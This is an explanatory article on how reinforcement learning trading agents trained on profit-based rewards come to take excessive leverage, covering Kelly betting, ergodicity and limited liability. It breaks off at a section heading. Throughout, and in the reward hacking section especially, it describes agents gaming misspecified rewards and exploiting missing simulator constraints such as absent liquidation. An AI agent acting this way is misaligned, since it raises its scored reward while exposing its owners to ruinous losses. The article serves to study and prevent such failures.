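# Reward misspecification and excessive risk-taking in reinforcement learning trading agents

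## How a trading agent is trained, and when its risk is excessive

A reinforcement learning trading agent is a program that learns by trial and error how to buy and sell. Its designer writes a reward function instead of trading rules. This function gives the agent a number after each step, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to maximize the expected sum of those numbers. Researchers have built such agents to divide savings among shares, quote prices as market makers, hedge options and break up large orders.

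The reward function also determines how large the agent's positions will be, even if the designer never considered position size. An agent trained on a reward that counts profit but omits some of the risk can learn to bet far more than its designer would have accepted. In an experiment, the size of its bets also depends on the position limit, a cap that the simulated market imposes regardless of the reward. Many published simulations cap positions at 100% of the agent's capital. An agent that would otherwise take larger positions will stop at 100% in these simulations, so its risk-taking will look moderate.

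### One step of training

Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the standard terms for investment managers. The state is what the agent observes, such as prices, its own holdings and perhaps the time of day. The action is a trade or a target position. The policy is the learned rule that maps states to actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …], where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight.

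*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) describes a currency-trading simulator. At the close of each hour, the agent observes the last 24 hours of market data and the state of its account, then picks one of ten actions, such as opening, adding to, reducing or reversing a position. The simulator fills the order at the next hour's opening price, so that the agent cannot trade at a price it has already seen, and deducts trading costs. At the end of that hour, it revalues the account at the closing price and computes the reward. Profit after costs has a weight of 1.00 in the reward, and ten other terms adjust it. Most have much smaller weights, such as 0.05 for the penalty on using too much margin, but the penalty for a forced liquidation has a weight of 2.00.

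The agent then updates its policy by revising its estimate of the total future reward each action will bring. Suppose its estimate for "buy" was 0.020, the reward for the hour was 0.010, and the best action available next has an estimate of 0.030. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, the new target for "buy" is 0.010 + 0.99 × 0.030, or about 0.040, and the algorithm moves the old estimate part of the way towards it. Saidd's agents go through a million such steps. The reward is the only information about the designer's wishes that the update uses, so if a position ten times as large earned ten times the reward, the estimate for the large position would rise accordingly.

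Halperin and colleagues call this standard form of training risk-neutral because it maximises average total reward and ignores the spread around that average. They say it is often inadequate for finance, especially where the reward is pure profit and loss.

### Three kinds of simulated market

Letting an untrained agent trade with real money is expensive, so nearly all training happens in simulation. The simplest simulators generate prices from a formula, such as a random walk with a small upward drift. Others replay historical prices. The most elaborate fill an artificial market with other trading programs, whose orders together set the price.

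Only the market of interacting agents responds fully to what the learning agent does. A replay uses recorded prices regardless of the agent's orders, and a synthetic path also ignores those orders unless the designer writes a price response into the formula. In *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2024) write that replay is sound when the market data evolve independently of the agent's actions and the agent's holdings follow from its trades by known accounting rules. They consider these assumptions reasonable for most portfolio problems but doubtful for executing large orders, where the price response is the main concern.

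Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues compared historical replay with interactive simulation in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019). In their replay, an order could use up the buy and sell offers on the exchange's book, which gives some price impact, but the historical orders kept arriving unchanged. A learning strategy may therefore exploit price patterns that would vanish in a market that reacted. They also note that nobody can be sure the artificial traders in an interactive simulation behave like real ones. A newer option is a generative model trained on records of orders and trades. In *TradeFM* (2026), the simulated price fell when the researchers injected sell orders and rose when they injected buy orders.

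The choice matters for position size. Ma and Huang (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance*, illustrate price impact with a purchase of just 100 Amazon shares in June 2012, which pushed the price up within a second. In a market without this effect, the thousandth share costs the same as the first, and profit grows in proportion to the position. Replaying historical data therefore removes one of the few natural limits on position size. Replay is also common. A literature search in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Market Making as a Stochastic Control* (2025) found that most market-making studies used historical data, followed by agent-based simulation and then fixed random price processes.

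### Exposure, leverage and liquidation

Exposure is the market value of an agent's positions, and leverage is exposure divided by the agent's own capital. In a cash account, as the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts explains, the customer pays the full price of whatever they buy, so leverage cannot exceed 1. In a margin account the broker lends money against the account as collateral. Take an account of $100 and a price fall of 10%:

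| Leverage | Position | Loan | Position after the fall | Account after the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | $90 | $90 |
| 5 | $500 | $400 | $450 | $50 |
| 10 | $1,000 | $900 | $900 | $0 |

The loan stays the same when the position loses value, so the account bears the whole loss. At leverage *L*, a fall of 1/*L* wipes out the account. A 10% rise would have earned $10, $50 and $100, so a reward based on profit encourages leverage. A further danger is that losses increase leverage. In the middle row, $50 of capital supports a $450 position after the fall, so leverage has risen from 5 to 9 without a trade.

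In practice the broker steps in before the account reaches zero. It requires the customer's capital to stay above a set share of the position, called the maintenance margin. A customer who falls below this requirement must add money, or the firm will likely sell some or all of the holdings, according to *Know What Triggers a Margin Call*, a guide from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. The firm can choose what to sell and need not give notice.

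If the maintenance margin is 5%, a price fall of (1/*L* − 0.05)/0.95 triggers liquidation. That is 15.8% at leverage 5 and 5.3% at leverage 10. The account at leverage 10 still holds about $47 at that moment, but if the broker closes the position, the account does not recover its loss even if the price recovers an hour later. Saidd's simulator caps leverage at 30 and sets maintenance margin at half the initial requirement. If that initial requirement is one-thirtieth of the position, as the cap suggests, a fall of about 1.7% breaches the margin rule at full leverage.

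### Misspecified rewards and reward hacking

Reward misspecification is a gap between what the reward function scores and what the designer wanted. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it precisely as a reward's failure to rank outcomes in the same order as the true objective. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the specified reward while lowering performance on the true objective.

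Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Write *J*₁(π) for the expected total reward of policy π under one reward function and *J*₂(π) for the same thing under another. The two functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

*J*₁(π) < *J*₁(π′) and *J*₂(π) > *J*₂(π′).

Let *J*₁ be expected profit and let *J*₂ be the objective of a designer who wants profit but cannot afford to lose the account. Moving from leverage 1 to leverage 10 on an asset with a positive expected return raises *J*₁ and lowers *J*₂, so the pair is hackable.

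Their main result is that, if the agent may choose among all policies, including randomised ones, almost any two reward functions will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The only exceptions are when the functions rank every policy identically or one of them is indifferent between all policies. In outline, the proof uses a coin toss to choose between the best policy and the worst, and varying the odds gives mixtures that cover every level of reward in between. If the two functions place some other policy at different points on this scale, a mixture lies between those points, and the functions rank that mixture and the other policy in opposite orders. The theorem still applies under a position limit, because the agent can mix whatever positions remain, but the limit does restrict how much a reversed ranking can cost.

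Skalse and colleagues point out that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. The theorem shows only that a harmful change of policy is possible, and training may never make that change. They also call their definition of hackability arguably too strict, because it counts a tiny reversal as much as a disastrous one.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart for his 1975 work on British monetary policy, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Some risk-adjusted scores fail in this way once an agent optimises them.

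Hacks can also come from the environment. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards from environments with missing constraints, but notes that the boundary is fuzzy. For example, if a trading simulator did not liquidate bankrupt accounts, an agent could hold a position through any loss and wait for it to recover. The remedy would be to fix the simulator. Saidd justifies building in margin rules this way, since an agent could otherwise learn to exploit leverage that no broker would permit.

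### What happens to a quantity the reward leaves out

Hackability concerns what could go wrong, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines where optimisation ends up. In its model, the designer cares about several attributes of the world and would like more of each, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The reward includes only some of these attributes. The first theorem is that if optimisation settles at a point, every attribute the reward omits is at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, and score higher, so optimisation would not have settled.

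For a trading agent, let the rewarded attribute be expected profit and the omitted one be spare margin, the capital left over after the maintenance requirement. Investors call this their cushion, and FINRA advises them to track it. Suppose the $100 account trades an asset that gains 1% on average per period, again with a 5% maintenance margin. Each extra $100 of exposure adds $1 of expected profit and uses up $5 of spare margin, but the reward includes only the profit. Spare margin drops from $95 at leverage 1 to $50 at leverage 10 and reaches zero at leverage 20, where any fall in the asset's price triggers liquidation. Because the reward omits spare margin, the agent runs it down to its minimum, which pushes leverage to its maximum.

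The mapping is imperfect. It holds only if the expected return after costs is positive, since an agent that expects to lose on every trade does best by not trading. The reward itself also gives an agent with a long horizon some reason to keep a cushion of capital, because liquidation cuts off later profits.

The harm from omitting an attribute from the reward depends on how far that attribute can fall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum may even be optimal. Their second theorem gives conditions under which the designer ends up arbitrarily badly off, including that the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In trading, the position limit sets the omitted attribute's minimum. With leverage capped at 1, the same flawed reward leaves $95 of the $100 spare, and with leverage capped at 20 it leaves nothing. If the agent settles at the cap in an experiment,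 that is evidence that it tends towards the limit, but extreme leverage can be observed only if the cap is high.

The model applies to fewer cases than people sometimes assume. In a 2026 review, Neth objects that it covers only rewards that omit an attribute entirely. Many trading rewards include risk but measure it crudely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) discuss Neth's review in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* and partly address the objection by giving a condition under which a reward sensitive to every attribute can still lead to catastrophe.

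### When risk counts as excessive

High leverage is not a mistake in itself, and some funds use it deliberately. An agent's risk is excessive only relative to some standard, and at least three standards are in use.

One is the mandate, the limits set by the owner of the money. These might cap leverage directly, or cap drawdown (the fall in wealth from its highest point so far) or value at risk (the loss that the account has only a chosen small probability of exceeding). Halperin and colleagues describe methods that maximise expected return subject to such limits. A written mandate is easy to check. It is also separate from the simulator's position limit, so an agent that stays under a cap of 30 may still break a mandated limit of 2.

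Long-run growth provides a standard for excessive risk that doesn't depend on the owner's preferences. Suppose that in each period a price either rises 12% or falls 10%, with equal chances. At leverage 1, one rise and one fall multiply the account by 1.12 × 0.90, a gain of 0.8%. At leverage 5, they multiply it by 1.60 × 0.50, a loss of 20%, even though the expected profit per period is five times as high. Growth peaks at a leverage of about 0.83, the Kelly fraction for this bet, and turns negative above about 1.67. Leverage beyond the peak is excessive by this standard because it adds risk and slows growth. The calculation requires the true probabilities, which an experimenter knows for synthetic prices but can only estimate for real ones.

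The simplest standard for excessive risk is the probability of ruin. At leverage 10, the same bet empties the account the first time the price falls, so half of all accounts are gone after one period and all but one in 1,024 are gone after ten. A probability of ruin means little without a time horizon and a definition of ruin, which may be liquidation, total loss or a drawdown large enough that the owner would stop.

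Whether a risk is excessive can depend on whether it is judged against the investor's mandate or the growth-maximising level. A pension fund that tolerates a drawdown of 10% would reject the growth-maximising position in the bet above, since two falls in a row would lose it about 16%. An agent can also exceed the growth-maximising level without breaching its mandate.

### A bad reward or bad learning

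An agent may take an oversized position because it has correctly optimised a misspecified reward, or because it has learned badly and the position is poor even by its own reward. Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often settles on policies that are not optimal for the reward it was given, so the second explanation is always plausible.

A trading agent may learn to bet heavily on a pattern that was profitable in the historical data only by chance. Some algorithms also systematically overestimate the value of actions, because they take the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Saidd's main experiments use Double DQN, which reduces this error by choosing the action with one network and estimating its value with another.

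The distinction matters because more data and better algorithms help an agent that has learned badly but may make an agent with a bad reward behave worse. Skalse and colleagues describe cases from other fields in which the specified and true rewards rose together early in training, but then the true reward collapsed while the specified one kept rising.

One way to test whether excessive risk comes from the reward or the learning is to shrink all the trained policy's positions and score both versions with the specified reward on data the agent has never seen. A higher score for the larger positions suggests that the reward is at fault, while a higher score for the smaller ones suggests that the learning is. Saidd's results cannot distinguish between these causes because they come entirely from the training data. Even unseen data can mislead when losses are rare and severe, because a test period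 without a crash makes larger positions look better than they are. Synthetic markets avoid this problem because the experimenter can calculate which position the reward favours and compare it with the agent's choice.

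## Why maximising expected profit favours the largest position

A repeated bet on a fair coin is about the simplest market for calculating which position a reward favours. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2023) gives an agent $100 and lets it stake a fraction *F* of its wealth in each round. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40% of it. The reward is the round's profit or loss. *F* must lie between 0 and 1, which limits the position to 100% of capital.

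### The coin toss under expected profit

An agent with wealth *W* wins 0.5*FW* half the time and loses 0.4*FW* the other half. Its expected profit is

½ × 0.5*FW* − ½ × 0.4*FW* = 0.05*FW*.

For a given *W* this is a straight line in *F*, and it slopes upwards. Its highest point is therefore at the right-hand end of whatever range the game allows, which here is *F* = 1. Over many rounds the tosses are independent and each one multiplies expected wealth by 1 + 0.05*F*. Writing *R*(*T*) for wealth after *T* rounds,

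E[*R*(*T*)] = *R*(0)(1 + 0.05*F*)ᵀ.

This too rises with *F*, however long the game lasts.

An agent that plans ahead still holds nothing back for later rounds. In the last round the best policy is to stake everything, which makes each dollar the agent brings into that round worth $1.05 in expectation. In the round before, the agent is therefore maximising 1.05 times its expected wealth, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change which stake is best. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, and discounting only changes the constants.

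In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) consider a variant that optimises the average reward per step over an endless run. This does not help either, because the method still takes an expected value first and would again choose the full stake.

The rules of the game set the cap at 1. If the agent could borrow without interest and stake twice its wealth, its expected growth would double from 5% to 10% a round. According to *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation*, a bettor who wants the highest mean bankroll on a favourable bet should stake everything, and borrow to stake more if leverage is available.

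### What happens to one account

At *F* = 1, one head and one tail, in either order, multiply the account by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, as the formula predicts, but three of the four are losses.

To find the stake that makes a single account grow fastest, take logarithms. Wealth after many rounds is a product of factors, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum, whose average settles down as the rounds accumulate. The expected change in log wealth per round is

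½ ln(1 + 0.5*F*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*F*) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1*F* − 0.2*F*²).

The bracket is largest where its slope, 0.1 − 0.4*F*, equals zero, which is at *F* = 0.25. Growth falls back to zero at *F* = 0.5 and is negative beyond it. The table compares the mean and median accounts after 100 rounds, starting from $100. The last row assumes an interest-free loan, which the rules of the game don't allow.

| Stake *F* | Mean wealth | Median wealth | Median growth per round |
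|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $346 | $186 | +0.6% |
| 0.5 | $1,181 | $100 | 0 |
| 1 | $13,150 | $0.52 | −5.1% |
| 2 | $1.4 million | practically zero | −37% |

The two middle columns move in opposite directions because a few enormous fortunes dominate the mean. At *F* = 1 an account needs at least 56 heads in 100 tosses to finish ahead, which happens about 14% of the time. More than half of the $13,150 comes from runs with 71 heads or more, and only about one run in 62,000 is that lucky. (Agents that Baumann and colleagues trained on this reward mostly lost money too.)

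A process is non-ergodic if its average over many parallel runs differs from its average along one long run. Profits in this game are non-ergodic because, at *F* = 1, the expected profit per round keeps growing, while in almost every run the average profit per round tends to zero as the account dwindles to nothing. Changes in log wealth, by contrast, have the same average across runs as over time for any fixed stake below the point of total loss. An agent that maximises expected log wealth therefore also maximises the long-run growth of its own account.

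John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, had found this rule decades earlier. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives tips over a noisy wire and bets at even odds. If a tip is right with probability *q* and wrong with probability *p*, staking everything maximises expected capital, but a gambler who keeps doing so goes broke with probability one. The Kelly fraction for these bets is *q* − *p*, or 20% of capital when the tips are right 60% of the time. Kelly proved that a gambler who stakes this fraction will eventually get ahead of one who stakes any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

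### Leverage

The physicist Ole Peters, later a co-author of the 2023 coin-toss paper, applied the same reasoning to an investor who can borrow. Peters (2009), in *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity*, assumes that the price follows geometric Brownian motion, the standard textbook model, with an average return μ and a volatility σ. Leave interest aside, and suppose the investor trades continuously to hold leverage at *L*. Expected wealth then grows at the rate μ*L*, and a single account grows in the long run at

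μ*L* − σ²*L*²/2.

The squared term comes from compounding. A gain of *x* followed by a loss of *x* multiplies the account by (1 + *x*)(1 − *x*) = 1 − *x*², which reduces growth by about *x*²/2 per period. Leverage of *L* turns each *x* into *Lx*, so the reduction becomes *L*²*x*²/2. Doubling leverage therefore doubles the expected return but quadruples the reduction in growth.

Growth is highest where its slope, μ − σ²*L*, is zero, which gives a leverage of *L* = μ/σ². Growth falls back to zero at twice that leverage. For an asset with μ = 5% and σ = 20% a year, growth peaks at *L* = 1.25 and falls to zero at *L* = 2.5.

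| Leverage | Growth rate of expected wealth | Long-run growth rate of one account | Chance of being ahead after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 68% |
| 1.25 | 6.25% | 3.125% | 65% |
| 2.5 | 12.5% | 0 | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | −25% | 21% |
| 10 | 50% | −150% | 1% |

These are continuously compounded rates, so −25% means the median account loses about 22% of its value each year. After ten years at leverage 5, the median account holds 8 cents for each dollar it started with, while mean wealth has grown twelvefold.

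Peters argues that anyone who measures performance by the expected rate of return has an incentive to take as much leverage as possible, because that measure rises linearly with *L*. He was writing about investors and their money managers after the 2007–2008 financial crisis, but the argument also applies to a learning algorithm because it depends only on the quantity being maximised. He also points out that the Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation, does not expose the problem. Leverage multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

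The damage can take years to show. Peters's formula gives an estimate of 16 years for the trend to outweigh the noise at leverage 5 in this example. After one year, 40% of the accounts at leverage 5 are still in profit. A researcher who tests an agent on a year or two of prices could easily conclude that its position was good.

An account in this model can't go bankrupt because the investor rebalances continuously, but in real markets prices jump and brokers liquidate positions. Peters also assumes that there are no trading costs, that borrowed money carries no premium and that the investor knows μ and σ exactly. He says his formula probably overstates the best leverage.

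Trading costs do impose one limit on an agent that cares only about expected return. A leveraged account must trade to keep its leverage constant, buying after rises and selling after falls, and it has to trade more the higher the leverage. Guasoni and Mayerhofer (2015), in *The Limits of Leverage*, show that beyond some point these costs use up the extra return. With a relative gap ε between buying and selling prices, the maximum is roughly

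0.32 × √(μ/(σ²ε)).

(Their introduction gives the constant as 0.3815, but their theorem and table both imply 0.3185.) For the asset above and a gap of 0.1%, this gives a leverage of about 11, nine times the growth-maximising level. So maximising expected profit doesn't always imply unlimited borrowing once the model includes costs, but the limit they impose is very high in a liquid market.

### Profits that do not compound

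Many trading simulators let the agent hold a fixed number of shares or contracts and add up its profits in dollars. The compounding argument no longer applies because the stake doesn't grow or shrink with the account, but the reward still favours the largest position.

de Lataillade, Deremble and colleagues (2012), in *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs*, solve this case exactly. Their trader has a signal *p* that predicts the next price change, may hold at most *M* contracts long or short, and pays a cost Γ for each contract traded. Apart from the cap, nothing restrains risk. If the trader moves from position π to π′, the expected gain in the next step is

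*p*π′ − Γ|π′ − π|.

As a function of the new position, expected profit after trading costs consists of straight segments with a kink at the current position. The value of future trading, calculated backwards from the last step, adds no curvature that would change this shape. The best choice is therefore either to keep the current position or to move all the way to a limit. Once the signal has been strong enough to justify a first trade, the trader is always at one of the limits, +*M* or −*M*, and reverses whenever the signal crosses a threshold in the other direction. Trading costs affect how often the trader reverses, but not the size of the position.

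If the designer raises the cap *M* from 100 contracts to 1,000, the optimal position grows tenfold, even though the signal and the reward haven't changed. De Lataillade and colleagues, who worked at the investment firm Capital Fund Management, note that firms sometimes handle risk entirely outside the trading system through such a cap. Someone has then chosen *M* as the largest position they are willing to hold.

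Unlike the coin toss, the additive case shows that a reward linear in profit leads the agent to take the largest allowed position even without compounding. Compounding explains why that position can be so bad for a single account. Kelly illustrates the difference with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, since his winnings add up instead of multiplying. A trading agent with a fixed number of contracts resembles him only as long as its losses stay small relative to its capital. If they don't, it runs out of money and has to stop.

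### Overestimating the edge

Changing the reward to log wealth removes the pull towards the limit, but the agent must still estimate how good its bets are. Aldous and Bruss (2023), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, calculate what a mistake costs. Take bets at even odds with a true winning probability of 0.5 + δ, where δ is small. A stake of *a* gives a growth rate of about 2*a*δ − *a*²/2, which is highest at *a* = 2δ. A gambler who misjudges δ by an amount ξ stakes 2(δ + ξ) instead, and grows at

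2(δ² − ξ²).

Suppose the true probability of winning is 52%. A gambler who knows this and wants to maximise log wealth stakes 4% of it. With the same goal, a gambler who believes the probability is 54% stakes 8%, and their wealth doesn't grow at all. One who believes it is 56% stakes 12%, and their wealth shrinks by about 0.24% a bet. Underestimates do less harm, because a gambler who sees no edge stops betting and keeps the money, whereas larger overestimates lead to larger losses.

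Errors of this size are normal in finance. With a volatility of 20%, an estimate of the average annual return from sixteen years of data has a standard error of 5 percentage points, as large as the 5% return in the leverage example. The estimate then has about a 16% chance of exceeding 10%, and an investor who trusts such an estimate will choose leverage above 2.5, where growth is negative. Averaged over all possible estimates (including negative ones, on which the investor sells short), an investor who treats the estimate as the truth gets a growth rate of zero, even though the edge is real and the objective is right.

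The same problem occurs in betting on horse races. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, notes that using estimates in place of true probabilities leads to overbetting, which increases risk and lowers returns. The method that gave Metel the best returns allowed for uncertainty in the estimates and wagered much less than standard Kelly betting.

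A common precaution is to stake a fixed share of the Kelly amount. In the leverage model, half the growth-maximising leverage keeps three quarters of the growth, while double the leverage keeps none, so it is much safer to err on the low side. *Optimal Betting* (2025) also reports a statistical reason: staking part of the Kelly amount with full knowledge of the market is equivalent to staking all of it on shrunken estimates. It is harder to say how much to shrink them. Aldous and Bruss tried adjusting the stake for the typical size of the error and, in preliminary work, found it difficult to improve on the plain rule. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (2025) still calls the problem open, though it proves that adding an option to the portfolio can protect against it in a simple model market.

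This kind of overbetting results from errors in what the trading agent has learned, rather than from a misspecified reward. It may be worse than the formulas suggest, because they assume that estimates are too low as often as too high, while learned estimates tend to be too high.

### Samuelson's objection

We have assumed so far that the goal is long-run growth of the account. The economist Paul Samuelson denied for decades that everyone should want this. In *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, Ziemba (2016) sets out Samuelson's arguments from papers and private letters, and concedes most of them while defending Kelly betting in practice.

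Samuelson argued that investors should maximise the expected value of their own utility function, which assigns a value to each level of final wealth, and that the logarithm is only one possible function. In his letters he compared three investors. Tom values wealth *w* at √*w*, Dick at log *w*, and Harriet at −1/*w*. Each can hold cash or a stock that, with equal chances, quadruples or falls to a quarter of its price. Harriet puts 2/9 of her money in the stock, Dick puts in half and Tom puts in all of it. Tom's median wealth never grows, because one rise and one fall cancel exactly. He accepts this for the chance of a fortune, and Dick's portfolio would leave him worse off by his own standard, no matter how many rounds he plays. Ziemba adds a fourth investor, Victor, who values wealth in proportion to its amount and borrows to buy more stock if he can. An agent trained on expected profit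 has the same utility function as Victor.

Samuelson also insisted that a long horizon doesn't make Kelly betting safe, and Ziemba's own simulation supports him. Ziemba simulated 700 favourable bets in a row, each with an expected gain of 14%, 1,000 times. Each run started with $1,000 and allowed no borrowing. The median final wealth under Kelly betting was $17,269, but 130 of the 1,000 runs did not finish ahead, and the worst ended with $18.

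One formula covers the whole range of tastes. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, sets Peters's result beside the one that the economist Robert Merton derived in 1969. With interest left out again, Merton's best leverage is

*L* = μ/(γσ²),

where γ measures the investor's aversion to risk. Dick has γ = 1, which gives Peters's answer. For the asset with a 5% return and 20% volatility, Harriet's γ of 2 implies leverage of 0.625, Dick's implies 1.25 and Tom's γ of ½ implies 2.5. As γ approaches zero, the best leverage grows without bound. Seen this way, a reward of expected profit is simply the choice of zero risk aversion, which the designer may have made without noticing.

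Peters and his collaborators present their programme, ergodicity economics, as a correction to mainstream theory. Toda also argues, more harshly, that it adds nothing to Kelly's work, has produced few testable predictions, and offers no solution to ordinary problems such as how much to save and invest over a lifetime of changing income.

Peters and his colleagues answer that maximising growth is not a matter of taste. In his 2009 paper, Peters calls the growth rate a null hypothesis because an investor lives through only one sequence of events and cannot collect from luckier copies in parallel universes. Personal circumstances may justify departing from it. On this view the logarithm comes from compounding, and when gains add instead of compounding, the same principle recommends maximising expected profit. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports a supporting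 experiment, in which subjects' choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility when the bets multiplied their wealth and a roughly linear one when the bets added to it. Toda notes that other economists have criticised the experiment. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* also objects that people can abuse the freedom to choose any utility function to justify reckless behaviour.

The experiment is evidence about how people choose, so it can't settle what a designer ought to want. Samuelson has the stronger argument on that question. Kelly himself conceded that if the betting stops after a set number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke against having a fortune. But Samuelson's position gives little support for extreme leverage. He thought Harriet, who is more cautious than Kelly, best matched how Wall Street investors behave. Even Tom, the boldest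 of his three, goes no higher than 2.5 in the example above.

### One owner, many agents

Some owners have reason to want risk-neutral agents. The forum post *Kelly betting vs expectation maximization* describes two gamblers at a casino, each with $100 and a 60% chance of doubling any stake. Alice can buy a hundred $1 tickets that win or lose independently. She should buy them all, and will probably leave with about $120. Bob can buy only one ticket per round, at any price. If he stakes everything each time, he has about a 0.6% chance of having any money left after ten rounds. A reader objects in the comments that a Bob who valued money in proportion to its amount would make those bets anyway and wouldn't regret them.

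A firm that runs many trading agents may be in Alice's position. Suppose it gives $100 to each of 10,000 agents that play the coin toss at *F* = 1, each with its own coin. After one round the firm has gained 5%, give or take about half a percentage point. If it pools the money and divides it equally again before every round, its total capital keeps growing at almost 5% a round. Any agent that staked less than everything would reduce the firm's expected profit.

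The firm needs to share out the money among its accounts because, if it leaves them alone for 100 rounds, more than half of the expected total comes from runs that occur only once in 62,000. With 10,000 accounts, it will probably have none.

Independence matters just as much, and trading agents seldom have it. Suppose an owner who wants growth divides capital equally among 100 agents, each trading a different asset with a 5% return and 20% volatility. The growth-maximising leverage for the combined account is 125 if the assets move independently, but only about 4 if every pair has a correlation of 0.3. Agents that learned from the same price history with the same algorithm may well hold similar positions, which would raise the correlation between their returns.

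### Whether the reward is misspecified

The objections concern when to call the result misspecification, not whether the derivation is correct. The reward usually differs from what the owner wants when the owner trades one account and reinvests the profits, but it may match what the owner wants at a firm that pools thousands of independent accounts.

The objection also applies to the usual remedy, a reward of log wealth. If the designer's preferences resemble Harriet's, this reward is misspecified too, and leads the agent to take twice the leverage she would choose.

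A position limit can hide all of these differences. If leverage on the same asset is capped at 1, an agent maximising expected profit would use leverage of 1 because that is the most the simulator allows. An agent maximising expected log wealth would also use 1, because its optimum of 1.25 is above the cap. The two agents would hold identical positions, and a researcher could tell them apart only by raising the cap or choosing a riskier asset.

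## How losses drop out of the reward

An agent that maximises expected profit gains nothing from a fair bet if its reward counts every loss in full. If the reward leaves out part of the loss, the same agent will seek out fair bets, and even some that lose money on average, because they are risky.

### A floor under the account

Suppose a price rises or falls 10% with equal chances, and an agent with $100 chooses its leverage *L*. A rise earns 10*L* dollars and a fall costs 10*L* dollars, so the expected profit is zero. Now suppose the simulator ends the episode (one complete run of the simulation) at bankruptcy and never lets wealth go below zero. Above leverage 10 a fall costs $100 however large the position, and the expected profit becomes

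½ × 10*L* − ½ × 100 = 5*L* − 50.

| Leverage | Profit after a rise | True loss after a fall | Recorded loss | Expected recorded profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $50 | $50 | $50 | $0 |
| 10 | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 20 | $200 | $200 | $100 | $50 |
| 50 | $500 | $500 | $100 | $200 |

At leverage 20 the agent holds $2,000 of the asset and owes $1,900. After a fall the asset is worth $1,800, which is $100 less than the debt. Nobody in the simulation pays that $100. The fall happens half the time, so the unpaid loss averages $50, which is the agent's entire expected profit. The agent in effect owns a call option, a contract that gains when a price rises but can't lose more than its cost. Options are worth more when prices move more, so the agent benefits from volatility itself.

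Even if the chance of a rise is only 45%, a leveraged bet can have a positive expected recorded profit. Above leverage 10, that expected profit is 4.5*L* − 55, which turns positive at a leverage of about 12.2 and reaches $35 at leverage 20. If leverage is capped at 10, the best policy is not to trade at all, so the agent looks prudent. Raising the cap to 20 makes full leverage the best policy. A training algorithm that adjusts positions in small steps might never reach that policy, because the expected profit falls to −$10 at leverage 10 before it starts to rise.

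A designer can add a penalty for bankruptcy, as Saidd does for forced liquidation, but a fixed penalty only raises the leverage above which the agent profits. In the fair bet, with a $100 penalty, the agent breaks even at leverage 20 and profits above it. To remove the incentive at every leverage, the penalty has to equal the unpaid loss.

In theory, a reward of log wealth should solve the problem because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but a program has to use a finite number instead. That number determines the leverage above which the fair bet has a positive expected reward. The threshold is about 17 if the reward for bankruptcy is −1, and about 1,470 if it is −5.

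Capping losses in the reward is a misspecification if the agent's owner has to pay the losses beyond the cap. Some brokers absorb losses beyond a customer's deposit. If the owner uses such a broker, a reward that caps losses at the deposit matches the owner's interests, at the broker's expense.

### Limited liability

Company law similarly limits shareholders' losses to what they invested, even if the company can't repay its debts. In *Risk-Taking Behavior with Limited Liability and Risk Aversion*, Gollier, Koehl and Rochet (1997) study a risk-averse firm that chooses how much to invest in a risky project. They show that the firm always takes more risk under limited liability than under full liability. If the firm's value is below a certain level, it will "bet for resurrection" by investing as much as it can.

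Tom, the investor from Samuelson's letters who values wealth *w* at √*w*, can switch abruptly from taking no risk to taking as much as he can. Suppose he may hold up to $2,000 of the fair ±10% asset and can't lose more than he has. With $100, the full position gives him an even chance of $300 or nothing. He values that at ½√300, or about 8.7, and keeping his money at 10, so he stays out. With $60, he values the full position at about 8.1 and keeping his money at about 7.7, so he takes the full position. He switches at $66.67, and an intermediate position is never best.

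An agent like Tom would have low average exposure if its account were usually healthy, so a researcher would need to report exposure separately for accounts close to bankruptcy to see the problem.

Employees can be in the same position as shareholders. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, point out that a trader who cares about their own pay may rationally risk enormous losses, because they lose only their job and perhaps their reputation even if those losses bankrupt the bank.

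### When future rewards restrain the agent

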